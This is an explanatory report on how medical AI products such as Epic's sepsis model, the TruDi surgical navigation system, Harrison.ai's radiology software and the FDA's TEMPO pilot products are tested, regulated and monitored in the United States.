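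Michigan's result was not unusual. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results ranging from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. The trade news site TechTarget reported that the sepsis model averaged 0.65 in a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using the scores the model produced as patients came in. They set the alert level at each site so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

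| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were also much closer to the outside results than its figures for the old version had been.

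But the new version still raises about three to seven false alarms for every correct one and misses 40% of cases at these settings. The score that triggers an alert also differs widely between sites, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's setting of 37. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model cannot give reliable scores that early. Every site had tuned the model first, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning.

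The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure accuracy, so a maker could quote the more flattering numbers without saying anything false. In the table, a patient counts as caught if any alert came before sepsis began, even days before. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, sensitivity fell to between 25% and 44%, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores were correct.

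Testing the old model on each hospital's own archived records, excluding every score from after the first treatment order, would have exposed its weakness before anyone switched it on.

### One fault in many places, and faults that arrive later

A software fault can affect patients everywhere the software is used, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the second Epic model. Shared software also makes a second opinion less protective, because a second hospital using the same program may get the same wrong answer.

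Makers can fix software remotely, but hospitals do not always switch to the new version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first Epic model in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement came out. Testing at several sites before release would find some shared faults. To look for the others, a maker can release the product to a few hospitals first and pool their results before expanding.

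Performance can also change after the sale even if nobody changes the code. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first Epic model just before and just after COVID-19 arrived. Alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified, but staff still had to deal with them. No test before 2020 could have predicted this. Hospitals can detect such a shift only by monitoring the product while they use it.

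Updates cause a different problem, because a change that improves one function can break another. Testing for this before release is simple in principle. The maker can rerun the old tests on the new version with every piece of equipment that customers might connect to it. A maker that skips some of that equipment can introduce a fault into a product that used to work, as happened with a navigation system for sinus surgery.

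### Injuries reported after a surgical tool gained AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new function identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

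In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters. From then until November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, describing at least ten injured patients. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

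Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The same surgeon had operated on both, and Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024. One suit claims that the company rushed the technology to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The parties to the federal suit were still arguing over evidence in February 2026, according to *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026).

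Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

The rise from eight reports to at least 100 does not show whether TruDi operations became less safe, because nobody has published the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used the system far more often after 2021, reports would have risen even if each operation was just as safe. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event.

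Recall records offer firmer evidence that the system sometimes showed the wrong position, but they also suggest causes other than AI. RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), a copy of an FDA record, describes a calibration fault from before the AI was added. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), which covers a later recall, lists a software design change as the cause.

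| Recall began | Products affected | Problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 14 suction instruments | Calibration faults, so the system displayed the tip's orientation wrongly | RegDataLab |
| November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Wrong calibration, with possible damage to the carotid artery | RegDataLab |
| September 2023 | 141 navigation systems | Wrong position for the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, after a software change | FDA |
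| July 2024 | 265 suction instruments | Wrong calibration, so the displayed tip position could be wrong | RegDataLab |
| October 2025 | 1,198 instrument adapters | Possible loss of accuracy with certain versions of a tracker | RegDataLab |

The November 2021 recall is especially hard to attribute to the AI, because it involved many instruments and came just as the AI was reaching surgeons. The system finds an instrument's tip with a magnetic sensor, and Acclarent described the AI as doing a different job. Still, the 2023 recall shows that a software change made the display wrong for one tool. According to the FDA record, this could lead to leaking brain fluid, impaired vision or damage to the skull base. The record doesn't mention AI or whether anyone was hurt.

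The FDA cleared version 3 of the system in July 2023, four weeks after receiving the application, without asking for tests on patients. The summary that Innolitics reproduces lists laboratory tests, including a comparison with a precise robot and a simulated operation in which the average error was 1.2 mm, within the 2 mm limit. Such tests are good at detecting when the system shows an instrument's tip in the wrong place, but only for the instruments and software versions the maker includes. They could not show whether surgeons trusted the display too much when it conflicted with what they saw.

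TruDi attracted the most attention, but it accounts for a small share of the reports about AI devices. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may concern hardware or may lack detail, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI goes wrong.

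### Ordinary care makes mistakes too

Supporters of faster access can fairly reply that radiologists also miss bleeds, doctors recognise sepsis late, and surgeons injured arteries before navigation systems existed. A list of the software's errors therefore proves little unless it is compared with what would have happened to the same patients without the tool.

One small trial suggests that a warning can be wrong most of the time and still help patients, if somebody is ready to act on it. MetroHealth, one of the four systems in the 2026 study, had earlier tested a sepsis warning system in its emergency department, in a randomised trial that Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) described in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*. The system used Epic's first model, the one that had done so badly at Michigan. Among 598 patients, those whose doctors and pharmacists saw the warnings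 got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial took place at only one hospital, and alerting a pharmacist may have mattered as much as the model's prediction.

Newer mammography software also does well by this standard. Older CAD mostly followed rules written by engineers, whereas newer products learn from the images. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. False alarms rose only from 1.4% to 1.5% (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*).

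Comparing ordinary practice with and without a tool can also show no clear benefit, as Fenton and Lehman and their colleagues found with the older CAD. Among Michigan's 2,552 sepsis cases, the first Epic model flagged only 183 (7%) in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Most of its correct alerts were for patients who did get antibiotics in time.

So the reply works when someone has measured results with and without the tool in similar patients over the same period, and has counted false alarms as well as misses. Results for separate groups matter too, since a tool that helps on average may still harm patients at a hospital with older scanners. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to get this evidence. If a trial is impractical, a health system can introduce the tool at some hospitals before others and compare them. Comparing a maker's accuracy figure with a published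 error rate for doctors is a poor substitute, because the two usually come from different patients and don't show how doctors behave when using the software.

Even good studies often don't measure whether a product helps patients. Wong and colleagues found that when the second Epic model correctly predicted sepsis, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised it, depending on the site. Staff could save lives by using that time to treat patients sooner, but the study wasn't designed to find out whether they did, or whether fewer patients died.

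To compare injury rates in sinus surgery with and without TruDi's AI function, researchers would need the number of operations in each group, the software version and instruments used, and the number of patients seriously injured. Such injuries are rare, so even a fairly large study is uninformative. If one operation in 5,000 normally damaged a major artery and the AI doubled that risk, 10,000 operations with the AI would produce about four injuries instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A registry covering many hospitals could collect enough cases, but surgeons would have to record every operation, including those that went well.

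## Should makers with earlier clearances be excused from review?

One way to bring products to patients sooner is to review a maker's first product and excuse its later ones from review. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA to do this for several kinds of radiology software. The company received its first US clearance in 2022 and had eight by the time it applied, according to *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket* in Radiology Business. The FDA refused the request in April 2026.

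### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered four types of software. Together they make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. A maker with one relevant clearance could have sold further products of these types without filing a 510(k).

| Type of software | What it does | Earlier clearance the maker would need |
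|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks suspicious areas on an image | Any detection, diagnosis or combined tool |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a suspicious area that the radiologist has picked out | Any detection, diagnosis or combined tool |
| Combined (CADe/x) | Marks areas and scores them | Any detection, diagnosis or combined tool |
| Triage (CADt) | Alerts radiologists to urgent scans | A triage tool |

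The fictional bleeding detector from the first section is a triage tool. Once it was cleared, its maker could have sold triage software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays without the FDA reviewing that product first.

In exchange, makers would have had to monitor each product's performance after sale under a written plan, let hospitals export the AI's results, and put the instructions inside the software. They could have sold only to sites that trained their staff, and the main users would have had to be qualified to read the images without the AI. The existing rules on quality systems, problem reports, recalls and inspections would also have stayed in force, as would the special controls for each type of product. Makers would still have had to test their products, but no FDA reviewer would have checked the tests before the products were sold.

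Congress lets the FDA exempt a type of class II device if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure its safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) lists what the agency generally considers:

- whether the device type has a significant history of false claims or built-in risks
- whether people know well which characteristics make it safe and effective
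- whether users would readily notice an important change before it caused harm, or the change would not materially raise the risk
- whether changes would be unlikely to move the device into another risk class

By law, if the FDA does not answer such a petition within 180 days, the petition counts as granted, which in this case would have happened around 20 April 2026.

In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the government had already proposed lifting 510(k) review from broad classes of AI and computer-aided detection software. The Biden administration dropped the plan after radiology groups and others objected, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported. Harrison.ai's proposal was narrower because it required an earlier clearance and added duties after the sale.

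### Does the United States lag behind?

Harrison.ai's case starts with patients who are waiting for their scans to be read. In its blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company writes that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. X-rays taken at night or in rural hospitals may go unread for a long time. Both figures come from the company's own petition. Other research, which the company's chief executive quotes in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), found that turnaround times for Medicare outpatient imaging roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024.

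Hospitals can already choose from more than 1,200 authorised radiology AI products, so a shortage of radiologists does not show that the FDA is the reason they use so little AI. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, points out that practices receive no dedicated payment for validating and monitoring AI, which gives them a reason to limit their use of it whatever the FDA does.

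The company's better evidence concerns how much each product can do. Abroad, its chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings, but the FDA has authorised it for five. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (RealClearHealth, 2026) makes this comparison. Keith Dreyer and James Hillis, the two Massachusetts General Hospital doctors who wrote the article, disclose board and research ties to Harrison.ai. Carey reports that the petition's chart of the gap came from a talk by Dreyer, so the article and the chart are not independent evidence.

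Dreyer and Hillis also cite a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States, and another in which the FDA had authorised one of 26 pathology tools on sale in Europe and Britain. The petition covered only radiology, so it would not have affected either group. Availability also does not show that a product is good. Some of these products may be on sale in Europe because regulators there asked for less evidence, as they did with stents.

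Still, the lag in radiology seems real, at least for some products. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool for four categories of findings. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that European customers were already using the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. It is a foundation model, meaning one trained broadly and then adapted to particular tasks, so the 510(k) route can handle such products, though slowly.

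Harrison.ai blames the narrowness of US products largely on reader studies. Suppose such a study needs 100 positive scans for each finding and 15 radiologists who read every scan twice, with and without the AI. A product with five findings would need up to 500 positive scans and 15,000 readings, while one with 124 findings would need up to 12,400 positive scans and 372,000 readings. Scans that show several findings would reduce these totals, but the work involved still gives companies a reason to drop rarer findings for the US market. Harrison.ai would rather rely mainly on standalone accuracy tests, arguing that clinicians routinely verify AI results.

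But when software covers many findings, its false flags add up, and testing the accuracy of each finding separately would hide this. Suppose the software wrongly flags each finding in 1% of healthy scans. If the errors are independent, about 5% of healthy patients get at least one false flag with five findings, and about 71% do with 124. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower, but radiologists could still face many false flags on healthy patients. A reader study can examine whether they would dismiss these flags or order more tests. The experiment in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong mammogram suggestions also gives reason to doubt that they check AI output as carefully as Harrison.ai assumes.

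Review looks less burdensome for triage tools. Harrison.ai filed a 510(k) for a new version of its triage software on 28 November 2025, while its petition was pending, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the clearance date as 3 March 2026. The process took 95 days, compared with a median of 142 for AI devices cleared in 2025. The evidence included a standalone test on archived CT scans from five US hospital network sites, according to Innolitics. For a product like this, an exemption would have saved about three months of review and the cost of filing, but the company would still have needed to test the software.

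### What the commenters said

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition, a majority of them against it. Innolitics sorted 20 of the comments and found a more even split, with six in favour, six against and eight in favour on certain conditions. Many of the commenters had money at stake, so the reasons they gave are more informative than the number on each side.

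Lunit, which also makes radiology AI, supported the petition. It argued that for experienced makers, repeating the 510(k) for every minor update or new type of lesion brings "diminishing returns for safety" while raising costs and delaying access. This is plausible for a minor update but less so for a new type of lesion, which may need different scans and a different way of establishing the right answer. Lunit also liked that unproven companies would still need review. That would protect patients, but it would also give established companies such as Lunit an advantage over new competitors.

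Other makers disagreed. RevealDx, which had received a clearance that month, asked the FDA to reject the entire petition because nobody has established how well surveillance of these products works after they are sold.

The American College of Radiology passed on its members' worries and listed ten changes it wanted if the FDA granted the exemption, but it did not ask for approval or denial. One worry was that a company could get an easy product cleared just to qualify a harder one for the exemption. The College therefore suggested requiring a closer match between the old product and the new one. For example, it said a clearance for flat chest X-rays should not exempt software for three-dimensional chest CT, but experience with chest CT could reasonably count towards abdominal CT.

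Members also feared that hospitals would become responsible for making sure the software works, without any funding to do so. A large hospital might manage, but a small practice would have to trust the maker's claims. The practice would also have less information, because exempt products would not have the public summaries that accompany 510(k) clearances.

The College also explains in its letter why the FDA would be unlikely to hear about errors. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a scan usually writes their own conclusion in the patient's report without filing anything with MAUDE. The College therefore wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry that compares performance across sites. It runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its description of how radiologists work is credible.

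RSNA opposed the petition outright, though it accepted that makers face real difficulties under the current rules. Its main objection was that performance depends on the training data, the patients and the type of image, so a company's success with mammography software is little evidence that its lung nodule software will work well. It also noted that a maker could have used the exemption for an entirely new product with a new design, not just for small changes.

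The National Center for Health Research criticised the FDA's criteria for exemptions. It argued that a clean record means little when so much reporting is voluntary and few good studies are done once products are on sale. It also argued that routine testing does not protect patients if many could be harmed before anyone notices that errors have increased.

The FDA's own assessment supports these doubts about surveillance. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had recognised its mechanisms for monitoring products on the market as "inadequate" (STAT News, *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices on*, 2026).

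### The FDA's denial

In terms of the worked example, Harrison.ai claimed that an earlier clearance makes the next tool more likely to be good, and that monitoring means someone will spot a bad one quickly. If both claims were true, early release could well be the better choice. The FDA rejected both in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026.

The outcome was not obvious beforehand. Aguilar (2026) points out in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* that the Trump administration had told the FDA to remove barriers for health AI companies, and that the new head of the agency's digital health centre had once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

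The FDA first said that a clearance covers one product and does not certify that the company is good at developing software. A company that followed sound methods the first time might not follow them again, or those methods might not suit the next task. To build a tool for a new condition, a company needs people who understand how doctors treat that condition, a representative set of scans of the right size, and a reliable way to determine which patients have it. The FDA said that Harrison.ai had offered no evidence that success with one product carries over to the next.

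The second objection was to treating detection and diagnosis tools as interchangeable. Tests of a detection tool measure whether the software, or a radiologist using it, locates the abnormalities in a whole image. A diagnosis tool starts from a spot the radiologist already finds suspicious, and tests measure whether its score separates harmful spots from harmless ones. A company could be good at the first task without ever having attempted the second. Harrison.ai had grouped the tools because the FDA's special controls for them are largely the same, but similar controls can still require different studies.

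The FDA also disputed the claim that radiologists would readily detect changes that made the software less safe. Whether users can notice such changes is one of the agency's criteria for an exemption. Radiologists can dismiss some obviously wrong marks at a glance, but the dangerous errors are harder to recognize. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. For other scans too, the correct diagnosis may become clear only after the AI has contributed to a wrong one.

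The last major objection was to the monitoring plans. Each maker would have judged the risk of its own product and decided how much monitoring was enough, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate the plans. The agency called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health". *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency argued it had neither the legal power nor a good reason to grant the exemption. A revised petition could let the FDA approve each plan in advance, but agency staff would then be reviewing every product before sale again, which would take up much of the time saved.

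Harrison.ai had argued that reports of harm from these types of software are rare. The FDA answered that errors such as false positives are not recorded as adverse events, and that its own review may be one reason there are few recalls and reports. The first answer is strong, and the second is reasonable but hard to test while every such product goes through review. In November 2026 Harrison.ai said that its software had processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no serious incidents reported. That is mildly reassuring, but incident reports leave out misses that no one noticed.

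The FDA suggested that makers use PCCPs for some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not address its main complaint, which is the amount and type of evidence required.

### One fact, two readings

According to the FDA's letter, over several years the agency put on hold every 510(k) submission that it later cleared under the product code for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. The reasons for each hold included problems with how the maker had tested performance or with the results. Many of these makers already had an earlier clearance for similar software.

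The FDA sees this as proof that review is needed, since even experienced companies sent in inadequate tests. Harrison.ai instead sees it as "a sign that the evidentiary expectations themselves merit a closer look". If every applicant gets the same kind of objection, perhaps the FDA is asking for the wrong thing or has not explained what it wants. Stern found that heart devices won approval faster once the FDA had published guidance, which lends this view some support.

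The company's version also differs from Carey's account of the letter. The company says the figure covers all submissions filed and that testing was the problem "in most cases", while Carey's account refers to cleared submissions and says "in each case". If the figure covers only cleared products, it leaves out the worst submissions, which the agency refused or the makers withdrew, so it cannot show how often review kept a bad product off the market.

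The fact does weaken Harrison.ai's argument in one respect, because makers with an earlier clearance still did not submit tests that the FDA accepted the first time. But a hold is a crude measure. A reviewer puts a file on hold whether it lacks one table or the software misses a third of cancers. It would also help to know how often the FDA puts other 510(k)s on hold. If it holds nearly all of them at some point, a 100% rate for this software is unremarkable.

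The FDA's files could help settle much of this, because they should show what each maker did to get its submission off hold. Suppose there were 50 holds. If 45 of the makers only had to explain their methods or rerun an analysis, with no change to the software or its claims, the company would be largely right, and patients would have waited months only for better documentation. If instead 20 of the 50 had to retrain the software, drop a finding or lower the accuracy they claimed, then without review 20 products would have reached hospitals with worse software or overstated claims.

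The FDA could then compare first-time applicants with experienced ones, counting only serious problems and including failed submissions. A narrow exemption like the one the American College of Radiology sketched would make sense if companies with an earlier clearance for the same type of software and the same part of the body had very few serious problems. If those companies had about as many as first-time applicants, trusting makers on their record would be hard to defend.

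None of this would capture products that makers had already cut down. Harrison.ai complains that the FDA tracks withdrawals and refusals but not the findings that companies remove in response to its feedback. The complaint is fair, and the company is well placed to supply some of the missing evidence. It could run the full version of its chest X-ray software at several US hospitals, without showing radiologists the output, and check how accurate it is on the roughly 119 findings that the FDA has not authorised. A reader study on a sample of the same scans could then show whether radiologists catch more disease when the software looks for 124 findings instead of five, and how many more healthy patients they send for further tests.

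## Can patients use a product first and its maker prove it later?

While the FDA was considering Harrison.ai's petition, it was setting up a small programme that lets patients use some unauthorised products as the makers gather evidence. It announced the pilot, called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), in December 2025. TEMPO postpones review, whereas Harrison.ai had wanted its later products permanently exempted. The FDA expects makers in the pilot to apply for authorisation eventually, using data from the patients they treated in the meantime.

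### How TEMPO works

The pilot depends on a Medicare payment experiment called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which began in July 2026 and should run for ten years. Medicare historically had no way to pay for care that relies on new apps or wearable sensors, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion*). Under ACCESS, an organisation receives recurring payments for managing patients' conditions, and it gets the full amount only if their health measurably improves.

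A product that claims to produce such improvements normally needs FDA authorisation. TEMPO lets a maker supply one without it, as long as the product is for care under ACCESS. The conditions fall into four groups:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic disease (high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, obesity or prediabetes)
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease (diabetes, chronic kidney disease or clogged arteries)
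- chronic muscle and joint pain
- depression or anxiety

The FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each group, so there could be 40 in all, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. Each product must be finished and must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The FDA also plans to exclude any product that could pose a serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare.

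The founding notice, FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), describes how a maker gets in. First the maker emails a statement of interest, which identifies the product, the claim it wants to make and the rules it wants the agency not to enforce. It doesn't have to send safety data yet. The FDA then asks some applicants for more information, such as:

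- evidence that the product is adequately safe and works as designed, and reasons to expect a benefit
- a plan for reducing risks and for collecting and analysing data from ordinary use
- performance goals and a statistical plan
- a date for applying for authorisation
- a schedule of interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress

The FDA thinks these things "may be helpful", so it can ask more of one maker than of another. If it accepts the product, it settles the conditions with the maker, such as label warnings and the records to keep. It also offers "sprint" discussions, of perhaps 45 days, to agree on a specific question about the later application. Joining the pilot doesn't guarantee that this application will succeed, and the FDA may ask for data beyond what the pilot produced.

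### The rules the FDA may leave unenforced

A maker can ask for relief from several protections at once. The first four in the table appear in the founding notice, and the fifth appears in the questions and answers on FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

| Requirement | What it normally does |
|---|---|
| Premarket authorisation | Makes the FDA review the evidence before the maker sells the product |
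| Investigational device rules | Control studies of unauthorised devices, and restrict how makers promote them and charge for them |
| Informed consent for research | Makes researchers explain a study's purpose, risks and alternatives before anyone joins |
| Ethics review | Requires an independent board to approve the study and keep an eye on it |
| Quality system rules | Make the company control and document how it designs, builds and corrects the product |

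The FDA says participants would generally have a compliant quality system, but it doesn't intend to ask for detailed documents about that system when selecting them. It decides case by case whether to excuse each maker from the other rules. The public list of participants, FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), gives premarket authorisation and investigational device rules as examples. As published in July, the list did not show whether the FDA had also excused a particular maker from the rules on consent and ethics review.

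Organisations in ACCESS that use a TEMPO product must get patients' "enhanced consent", which means telling them that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive certain data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*. This is less than research consent normally involves. A patient who hears only that a product is in an FDA pilot could easily take that as a recommendation, even though the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the product works for the use in question.

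Many makers in the TEMPO pilot could probably have run an ordinary study without waiting for the FDA. Morgan Lewis points out that only studies of significant-risk devices need the agency's approval, and TEMPO excludes products with a potential for serious risk. But in an ordinary study, makers would have needed patients' consent and an ethics board's approval, and they could not have sold the product commercially during the study. Morgan Lewis counts permission to charge for an investigational device among the pilot's more significant benefits. A maker can therefore earn money from the patients who supply its evidence, which helps a small company survive but gives it less reason to gather that evidence quickly.

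### The first four products

On 22 July, the FDA (2026) named the glucose sensor company Dexcom as the first participant in its digital device pilot. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

| Maker and product | What it does | Who should not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Combines glucose readings with AI advice, helps screen for diabetes and prediabetes | No exclusions listed |
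| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians start blood pressure drugs and adjust doses | People with heart failure, on dialysis, pregnant or with active cancer, among others |
| Limbic, Unpacked | Delivers talking therapy by telephone through an AI voice | People with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80 |
| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | Phone app for depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication | People with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder |

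Accounts differ on which of them use generative AI. Becker's Behavioral Health names Cadence's and Limbic's products. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes Dexcom's as generative and Cadence's as "algorithm-driven". Cadence (2026) mentions only "AI-assisted functionality" that operates within fixed safety checks. Limbic's product is clearly generative, and Innolitics considers it the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge. Innolitics knows of one cleared product with a voice agent, UpDoc, but its AI has a limited role.

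ACCESS is only a few months old, so it is too early for results. A maker that joined in August and reports every six months would send its first report in February 2027.

The exclusions in the table remove many of the most vulnerable patients. Critics still object that the companies are largely setting their own safety limits, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a company blog post that doesn't name the critics. The objection has some merit, since each maker proposes its own intended use, risk plan and performance goals, although the FDA can reject them.

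Some of the accepted uses also seem riskier than the examples the FDA gave at the launch, which were prediabetes, back strain and depression. HypertensionOS helps change prescriptions for adults with stage 2 hypertension, the more severe grade. Too high a dose can make an older person faint and break a hip. The fixed checks and the prescribing clinician should prevent most such errors, but that is one of the things the pilot has to test.

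### What Limbic had tested

Limbic has published more about its product than the other three. Its chief executive, Ross Harper, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* that the company gave the FDA more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Innolitics examined the most important public study, a randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

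The researchers recruited 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one therapy-style session with a licensed human therapist, an ordinary large language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety software. That software checks what the patient says, gives the model narrow instructions, and checks its reply before the patient sees it. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session.

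On a standard scale of therapist competence, the models averaged 4.5 inside Limbic's software and 3.2 on their own. Limbic's version also did better than the human therapists, with about three quarters of its sessions scoring higher than the cutoff for the top tenth of the human sessions.

This is good evidence that the software can hold a competent therapy session. It doesn't show whether patients get better, because the raters judged transcripts and each volunteer had only one session. The Medicare patients in the pilot have clinically significant depression or anxiety and will presumably talk to the software many times.

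The published tests of single components are harder to interpret. One component, which looks for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others, had an F1 score of 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of risky messages that the software catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. A score of 0.69 could mean that both are 69%, or that the software catches 95% of the risky messages and 54% of its alarms are correct, which would be much safer. The difference matters because, although Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts at the start, a depressed patient can develop them during treatment.

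A clinician is supposed to catch what the software misses. Limbic's clinicians review each patient's progress and sessions, receive safety alerts as they happen, and can take over. But Harper also says the AI lets the company "massively increase the number of patients that we can support", and close supervision gets harder as that number grows. If one clinician looked after 300 patients and each had a 20-minute session every week, there would be 100 hours of therapy a week, far more than one person could listen to. The clinician would have to rely on the software's alerts to decide which sessions to check.

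### Can data without a control group show a benefit?

The founding notice calls for performance goals, which are targets the maker fixes in advance, but not for a control group. The lack of a control group is a serious weakness for chronic conditions, because many patients would improve without the product.

Suppose 1,000 people join a software-based blood pressure programme because of a high reading, and their readings average 158. Some of those readings were unusually high for the person, so a second reading a week later would average 152 without any treatment. Over the next six months, their own doctors adjust their drugs as usual, which lowers the average by another 5 points, and the software lowers it by 2 more. The maker can truthfully report that blood pressure fell 13 points, from 158 to 145, but a reader couldn't tell from this that the software accounted for only 2 of them. A similar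 group without the software would have dropped by 11.

The same problem arises with depression, since people tend to look for help when they feel worst and many would recover somewhat anyway. The problem is worse when patients quit. If 200 people start using an app, 120 answer the final questionnaire and 72 of those feel better, the maker can report that 60% improved. If none of the other 80 got better, the true figure is 36%.

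Relative figures can also mislead when the starting level is missing. Cadence says peer-reviewed research on its existing service found a 70% relative increase in blood pressure control. That could mean a rise from 10% of patients to 17%, or a much larger gain, from 40% to 68%. Cadence's announcement gives neither the starting level nor the comparison group.

Data from ordinary use are better at revealing some harms. If a product seriously harms one patient in 500, a study of 227 people has about a 63% chance of including no such case. Among 5,000 Medicare patients there would be about ten. This is an advantage of the pilot, since a trial of that size would be expensive. This advantage is greatest for harms that rarely happen otherwise. Falls and suicide attempts occur without any software, so ten among 5,000 patients would mean little without an estimate of how many to expect.

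A maker could get a control group fairly cheaply. If 2,000 patients signed up, the company could randomly choose half to start at once and have the other half receive ordinary care for three months before starting. Comparing the two groups at three months would remove most of the problems above, and everyone would still get the product. Patients would know whether they were waiting, which could affect how they rate their mood, and three months would be too short to show any effect on strokes. But the comparison would be much better than a before-and-after figure, and the FDA could ask for it as a condition of joining.

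The makers have their own reason to want this. Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA has strongly preferred prospective trials with a specific outcome when it reviews devices, and that the value of the pilot's data alone "remains to be seen". A company could treat thousands of patients and then learn that it still needs a prospective trial. Those patients would have taken the risk of using an unproven product, and their data would not have settled whether it works.

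### Germany's fast track has a deadline

Germany has run a related scheme for digital health applications (DiGA) since 2020. Under its Digital Healthcare Act of 2019, doctors can prescribe apps from an official list, and the public health insurers, which cover nearly nine in ten residents, must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps go on the list.

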